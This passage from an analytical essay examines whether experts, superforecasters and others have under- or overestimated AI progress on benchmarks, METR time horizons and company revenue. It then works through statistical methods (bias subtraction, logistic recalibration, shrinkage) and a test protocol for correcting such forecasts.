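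The institute says the 2026 question will settle at 33% or more, so the median was clearly too low. But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment below the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. With five successes in 15 attempts, a 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The commenter adds that earlier models had each solved only one problem but had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. The result is stronger evidence about this question than about the experts' view of AI in general.

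The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April, so the experts' median of 3.4 hours implied that the record would double about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.0 for the public.

METR's May result of 3 hours and 6 minutes already shows that the public's median forecast was too low. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were only 18 and 24 minutes above that result, respectively, with more than seven months left for further progress.

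Before the deadline, these comparisons can reveal only underestimates. The panel's forecasts for 2026 may include overestimates that nobody can identify before January 2027.

The panel's results also suggest that superforecasters no longer always expect less AI progress than experts do. In 2022 they gave all four AI outcomes in the tournament much lower probabilities than experts did. In 2026 their median forecast for METR's tasks was slightly above the experts', and they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. But in the survey from late 2025, experts still tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed.

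### Forecasts for December 2026

Cotra's next forecasts will provide another test. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 is $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. Press reports from August suggest that this median may again be too low. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026), and OpenAI's was above $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026). The total is more than $105 billion without xAI. But the Anthropic figure came from an unnamed source, and revenue could still fall before December.

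Her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at 50% success is 24 hours. As she noted, METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long accurately, so the question may have no clear answer.

### Direction of the errors by question type

The benchmark errors were large for forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 and smaller in the AI Digest survey, but this doesn't show that forecasters have learned. The AI Digest respondents were unusually bullish about AI and forecast about one year ahead. The panel's experts made a large error on programming problems a year later. Researchers would need to ask the same kind of forecasters similar questions over several years to separate learning from these differences.

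The data sets also overlap. Steinhardt's contests and the tournament both include MATH, so language models' rapid improvement on that one benchmark contributes to two findings of underestimation.

In the table below, a minus sign means forecasts were too low and a plus sign means they were too high. For AI, "too low" means AI advanced faster than forecasters expected. Only the 2016 survey's row comes from a set of probabilities for yes/no milestones. The other rows show the direction of a bias but not its size in the Brier score.

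| Question type | Forecasters | Forecast year | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | AI researchers | 2016 | Near zero |
| Benchmarks | AI experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's contests | 2021–2023 | − |
| Benchmarks | Metaculus | Settled by 2023 | − |
| Benchmarks | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | − |
| Benchmarks | Domain experts in the tournament | 2022 | −, within chance |
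| Olympiad gold | Both tournament groups | 2022 | −, settled early |
| Benchmarks | AI Digest respondents | 2024–2025 | Mixed; − on Cybench |
| Benchmarks | Cotra | 2024 | Mostly + |
| Programming problems | Expert panel | 2025 | −, on a small test |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Public | 2026 | − |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts and superforecasters | 2026 | Open in May 2026 |
| Computing power and papers | Metaculus | Settled by 2023 | + |
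| Economic indicators | Metaculus | Settled by 2023 | Slightly +, within chance |
| AI company revenue | AI Digest respondents and Cotra | 2024–2025 | − |
| OpenAI risk ratings | AI Digest respondents | 2024–2025 | −, three questions |
| Public concern | AI Digest respondents and Cotra | 2024–2025 | + |
| Climate technology | Both tournament groups | 2022 | + (too much progress) |

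## Whether past bias can correct new forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated AI benchmark scores and revenue. Raising their next forecasts by the size of the last error helps only if the bias is large compared with how much it changes from one period to the next. For AI milestones, there are barely enough periods to judge whether this is true.

### Two ways to correct a forecast

The simpler method subtracts the estimated unconditional bias:

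corrected forecast = forecast − estimated bias

If past forecasts were ten percentage points too low, the bias is −0.10, and subtracting it raises a new forecast of 35% to 45%. But the same subtraction turns 95% into 105%, which isn't a probability. If past forecasts were ten points too high, the correction turns 4% into −6%. An analyst can cut the results off at 0% and 100%, but then she claims certainty about milestones that the forecaster thought might or might not be reached.

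Adding percentage points can also distort small probabilities, even when the results stay between 0% and 100%. In her forecasts for the end of 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and development, and a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. Adding ten points would double the first probability and multiply the second by 21. A shift on the log-odds scale changes small probabilities less. Moving a forecast from 50% to 60% adds 0.405 to its log-odds, and adding the same amount to Cotra's forecasts gives 14% and 0.75%.

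The other method passes each new forecast through the intercept and slope from logistic recalibration:

corrected log-odds = α + β × log-odds of the forecast

For the 2016 expert survey, α was −0.31 and β was 0.47. A new forecast of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.47 gives 0.65, and subtracting 0.31 leaves 0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 58%. The same correction changes a forecast of 95% to 75%. The corrected probability always stays between 0 and 1.

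Researchers who study AI forecasting systems call this method Platt scaling. It has only two parameters, so it can't correct every pattern of miscalibration, even with unlimited data. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs an example in which forecasts remain miscalibrated after the best possible fit.

### When a correction helps

Suppose the bias in each period is a lasting bias μ plus independent variation with variance τ². The analyst estimates the bias from one past period, and her estimate has sampling variance σ².

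If she leaves the new forecasts alone, the expected squared bias is μ² + τ². If she subtracts the whole estimate, μ cancels out, but the variation of both periods and the sampling error remain, giving 2τ² + σ². Full correction therefore improves the expected Brier score only if

μ² > τ² + σ²

She can also apply only a share k of the correction, which is called shrinkage. The expected squared bias is then (1 − k)²μ² + τ² + k²(τ² + σ²). It is smallest when

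k = μ² / (μ² + τ² + σ²)

For example, let the lasting bias be 0.10 and the standard error 0.07, as it was for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey if they were independent:

| | Bias varies a lot (τ = 0.10) | Bias varies little (τ = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared bias without correction | 0.0200 | 0.0109 |
| With full correction | 0.0249 | 0.0067 |
| Best share to apply | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| With the best share | 0.0160 | 0.0046 |

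Full correction makes the forecasts worse in the first case and better in the second. Partial correction is safer, because applying any share of the correction up to twice the best share improves the forecasts somewhat. But even the best share lowers the Brier score by only 0.004 or 0.006, compared with the experts' score of about 0.2 in the 2016 survey.

The larger value of τ is quite plausible for AI. If fast and slow periods of AI progress cause errors on the survey's tasks to have a correlation of 0.1, τ is about 0.12, and the best share of a ten-point bias to correct for is only about a third.

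In practice the analyst knows neither μ nor τ and can't separate them using a single past period. A ten-point bias in one survey could be a lasting fault or the result of an unusually fast year. More periods show how much the bias varies, and averaging n of them reduces τ² + σ² in both formulas to (τ² + σ²)/n. With τ = 0.10, using four past periods instead of one raises the best share from 0.40 to 0.73.

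Adding more questions from the same period doesn't have this effect, since it reduces only σ. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) shows how to estimate the gain from recalibration in advance, with a confidence that grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts. That estimate holds only if new errors follow the same pattern as old ones.

Correcting a set of new forecasts by c points improves them exactly when they are off by more than c/2 points in the expected direction. For example, raising forecasts by ten points improves them if they are six points too low but worsens them if they are only four points too low.

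An analyst can also shrink a logistic recalibration by moving α partway to 0 and β partway to 1. Applying half of the correction from the 2016 survey gives α = −0.155 and β = 0.735, which lowers a forecast of 80% to 70%. The full correction would lower it to 58%.

### Tests on AI systems that forecast

AI forecasting systems answer far more questions than human experts do, so most of the recent tests of logistic recalibration use their forecasts. The questions are mainly about politics, economics and other news. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts from two quarters improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions.

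The same synthesis describes a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Recalibration improved the system's score to 0.0934, which beat the crowd's, but the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated. An informal check on a different set of questions did not reproduce the result.

A correction can lose its value when the questions change. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared three versions of one correction on the same benchmark:

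| Source of the correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the benchmark's other questions | 0.1071 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.1076 |
| Fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

The correction that researchers had fitted to other data did worse than a fixed correction, which required no fitting. Fixed corrections don't always work either. Following an earlier study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of another system's forecasts by √3, which worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

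How much recalibration helps also depends on what the forecaster has already learned. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers fitted a correction on half of the questions in each field and scored it on the other half. The correction lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for four untrained models, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained ones. Experts who have studied their own past errors may likewise have little left to correct. The researchers split the questions at random, so the test doesn't show whether the correction would still work in a later period.

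*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested a correction by leaving out one forecast at a time and fitting the correction to the rest. The rest could include forecasts of the same question made on other dates, so the fitting data could already contain the answer. The paper says that its results may be optimistic and don't establish how the correction would do on unseen questions. An analyst of AI milestones would have the same problem if she split her data by forecast instead of by question.

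### Corrections in geopolitical tournaments

Human forecasters of world events provide an older test. Baron and colleagues looked for the factor by which to multiply a group's log-odds, using 80 two-option questions from the first year of a geopolitical tournament. They split the forecasters into experts and non-experts by how each had rated her own expertise on the question:

| Group forecast | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
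|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |

These gains are much larger than those from correcting a ten-point average bias. They are also overstated, because Baron and colleagues fitted each factor to the same questions they used to score it.

The factors are less certain than the paper's reported errors of 0.03 to 0.09 suggest. Those errors measure how much a factor moves when one question is left out. Converted into ordinary standard errors, they are about nine times larger, between 0.3 and 0.8. The factors are still clearly above 1, so the group forecasts were not extreme enough, but the right amount of correction is uncertain.

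The best extremizing factor also differs between groups of forecasters. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that it depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Experts needed less correction than non-experts in the tournament, and AI researchers who follow the same results might need even less. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a related concern that choosing a factor gives the analyst one more number to adjust.

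In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used data from the same series of tournaments to estimate how much of the error comes from bias. Their model has three components: bias (a consistent lean up or down), noise (variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes) and missing information. They estimated that eliminating noise would lower the Brier score by roughly 50%, and eliminating bias by roughly 25%.

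Most groups in the geopolitical study gave too much probability to change. About 19% of the events happened, and the estimated bias of untrained individuals would by itself have raised their average forecast to about 33%. Forecasters expected too little change in AI benchmarks, so a correction based on the geopolitical results would push benchmark forecasts the wrong way. Some of the measured geopolitical bias may also come from the choice to use forecasts from 30 days before each question settled.

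Noise tends to make an individual's probabilities too extreme. A slope below 1 can limit the damage from both noise and overconfidence, but subtracting an average bias does nothing about noise. Simple averaging of a group's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, according to *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues. An averaged forecast therefore keeps most of its members' bias, so correcting bias is more worthwhile there than in an individual's forecast.

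### Survey biases in economics

Economists have records long enough to test whether a measured bias lasts. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, used decades of professional forecasts of the US economy. Each quarter after the first 40, they estimated the average error from the data available at the time and corrected the next forecast by that amount.

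| Type of forecast | Variables | Improved | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, inflation, employment and housing | 12 | 1 | From 1% lower to 42% higher |
| Interest rates | 8 | 8 | From 6% to 40% lower |
| Differences between interest rates | 3 | 0 | From 6% to 14% higher |

For most variables, applying the correction would have produced larger errors than leaving the forecasts alone. This may partly be because the tests lacked the power to detect a stable bias. Eva and Winkler think it more likely that the biases changed over time, which corresponds to a large τ.

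Interest rates were the exception because they fell for decades and forecasters kept underestimating the fall. This is the best precedent for correcting AI forecasts, since benchmark scores and AI revenue have also moved in one direction while many forecasters underestimated the change. But the economists had ten years of quarterly errors before they made the first correction, while the AI record covers a few years, with mostly different forecasters each time. A correction learned from a long trend also pushes forecasts in the wrong direction if the trend reverses.

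Another bias that persisted in the economic data was that individual forecasts strayed too far from the group's average. Moving individual forecasts towards the average may be more reliable than shifting the average itself.

### Question types and forecaster groups

A single correction for all AI questions would be a mistake, because forecasters have underestimated benchmarks but overestimated computing power and public concern. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has a formula for this situation:

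corrected log-odds = α + β × log-odds of the forecast + δ for the type of question

All questions share the same slope, but each type of question has its own offset δ. In the paper, the types are the nine question sources. The system was overconfident on questions from one prediction market and underconfident on those from an economic database. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, which pulls them towards zero, much as partial pooling does.

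For AI milestones, the types of question could be benchmarks, revenue, computing power and public opinion. Some types may have too few questions, since the AI Digest survey for 2025 had five about benchmarks and only one about revenue. The analyst must also define the types before she sees the errors, because otherwise she could choose a grouping that makes the past biases look consistent.

Corrections may not carry over between groups of forecasters either. The combined revenue of three AI companies was 1.9 times what respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected, according to figures in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the actual figure at about $20 billion. Multiplying the scenario's forecast by 1.9 would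 have given $34 billion, turning a 10% underestimate into a 70% overestimate. However, the AI Futures Project had a few more months of data than the survey's respondents.

### Forecasters who revise by themselves

Experts read the news and look back at their own mistakes. If they have already raised their forecasts in response, a correction based on their old errors adjusts for those errors twice. Suppose experts were ten points too low last year and have since raised their forecasts by seven. They are now three points too low, and adding the full ten points would leave them seven points too high. A full correction makes the forecasts less accurate once experts have closed more than half of the gap themselves.

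The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose between surveys in mid-2025 and April–May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to rate that impact on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture.

| Group | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Change |
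|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison includes only people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

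We can't infer from this how much of the panel's benchmark bias has gone, because the question was about AI's effect on society in 2040, and levels on this scale don't convert into probabilities of reaching a benchmark score. But the change is in the same direction that a correction would push the forecasts, so a correction risks counting the same lesson twice.

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports a larger revision within a single survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. When OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath went from about 12 points too low to about 4 points too high. Adding 12 points to the later median to correct for the earlier error would have increased its error from about 4 points to about 16.

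An announcement like this raises the starting score. Forecasters take that into account immediately, but they might still underestimate how fast scores rise from there. An analyst can allow for this by correcting the forecast gain instead of the forecast level. For revenue, the analyst would correct the growth factor. The actual factor in 2025 was about 1.4 times what the survey's median implied, so a full correction multiplies the next forecast growth factor by 1.4.

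### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's median forecast of $110 billion for the three companies' revenue in December 2026 doesn't seem to correct for her earlier underestimate. For 2025 she forecast $17 billion, about 3.8 times the starting figure she had, and the result was $30.5 billion. Her new forecast implies similar growth, at 3.6 times the 2025 result, though she describes it as a roughly fivefold increase.

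Correcting for all of that error would raise her 2026 median to about $200 billion. But part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. With a current one, the same growth factor would have given $24 billion for 2025. Correcting only for the remaining shortfall would raise her median to about $140 billion.

The latest press reports support an upward correction. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is close to $70 billion, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Adding Anthropic's reported revenue brings the total to about $135 billion, not counting xAI. But the OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources and is much higher than the one reported in August, so the two may not be comparable. The total is also well inside the range to which Cotra gave a 60% chance.

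Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number, suggests the opposite lesson. When she made the forecast, the highest score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 is 169. She overestimated most benchmarks in 2025, so a correction based on her track record would lower her median.

*GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. Lowering Cotra's forecast by more than two points would therefore have put it below a score AI has already reached. If the index keeps rising at the rate she used, it will end the year at about 172, slightly above her uncorrected forecast. New records come in jumps, so the index could also stay at 167.

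One forecaster's revenue error looks likely to keep the same direction in consecutive years, while their benchmark error looks likely to change direction. Two unresolved forecasts are weak evidence, but they give some reason not to assume that a forecaster's bias is stable.

### From short-range to long-range forecasts

The most important AI forecasts concern dates decades away, but the measured biases come mostly from forecasts looking one to three years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

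This is a reason not to pick long-range forecasters by their short-range record, but it doesn't show whether a bias shared by all the participants carries over to long-range forecasts. Suppose everyone underestimates AI by ten points at every horizon and their forecasts otherwise differ only by chance. Short-range accuracy would then be uncorrelated with long-range beliefs, yet the same correction would improve everyone's forecasts at both ranges.

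The correlations are also limited evidence on whether past bias can correct new forecasts. The accuracy scores covered energy, weapons and other subjects as well as AI, and they don't show whether a participant's forecasts were too high or too low. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill for a correlation to detect. It is too early to know which beliefs about 2100 are mistaken.

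Better evidence should come when the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%. The institute plans to test whether people who were accurate in the short run are also accurate over five to eight years.

Even if forecasters make the same mistake at every range, the bias in their probabilities won't be the same. Suppose they expect milestones to take 1.5 times as long as they really do. If milestones arrive at a constant rate of 0.10 a year, the forecasters assume a rate of 0.067, with these results:

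| Years ahead | True probability | Forecast | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 63% | 49% | −0.15 |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | −0.03 |

An analyst who measured the bias at one year and applied it at ten would remove only about a fifth of the error. Correcting the dates, by dividing each forecast waiting time by 1.5, would work better. But this assumes that forecasters misjudge the speed of progress by a constant factor, and in Levermore's test on the 2016 survey, moving the dates by that factor in either direction made the score worse.

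### A test protocol

A fair test is to fit the correction to one cohort of questions, then score it on the next cohort without changing it. For AI milestones, the steps could be as follows.

1. Choose two cohorts by the dates on which the questions opened, with similar forecasters and the same question format. The AI Digest surveys for 2025 and 2026 are a natural pair.
2. Recode the first cohort so that higher values mean faster progress. Estimate the bias for each type of question and the calibration slope, and choose how much of each correction to apply.
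3. Write down the complete rule, including the question types and the treatment of annulled questions, and store a dated copy before any outcome of the second cohort is known. Forecasters shouldn't see it before they answer, or they may apply it themselves.
4. Wait until every deadline in the second cohort has passed. Then score the original forecasts, the fully corrected ones and the partly corrected ones on the same questions.
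5. Calculate the difference in score question by question, and estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole groups of linked questions.
6. Add the second cohort to the data, fit the rule again and freeze it for the third.

It is too late to run a completely clean test on 2026. The AI Futures Project announced that the survey would close on 25 January, and anyone who designs a rule now has seen nine months of results. An analyst who knows that revenue has grown quickly might unintentionally choose a larger correction. She could still fit a rule to the 2026 outcomes and freeze it before the survey for 2027.

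If the forecasts are ten percentage points too low and the errors have a standard deviation of 46 points, as in the 2016 survey, the test needs about 340 independent questions for the expected gain from a ten-point correction to be twice its standard error. The 2025 survey had 11 questions. One round can therefore reveal a very bad rule, but researchers would have to pool several surveys over several years to confirm a good one.

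Forecasts already on record can add to the total. Cotra named five tasks that she thinks AI will probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably won't, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. The tasks include planning a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Expressed as probabilities that AI will be able to do each task, her predictions are five forecasts of about 80% and five of about 20%. If the ten outcomes are independent, the standard error of her estimated unconditional bias will be 0.13.
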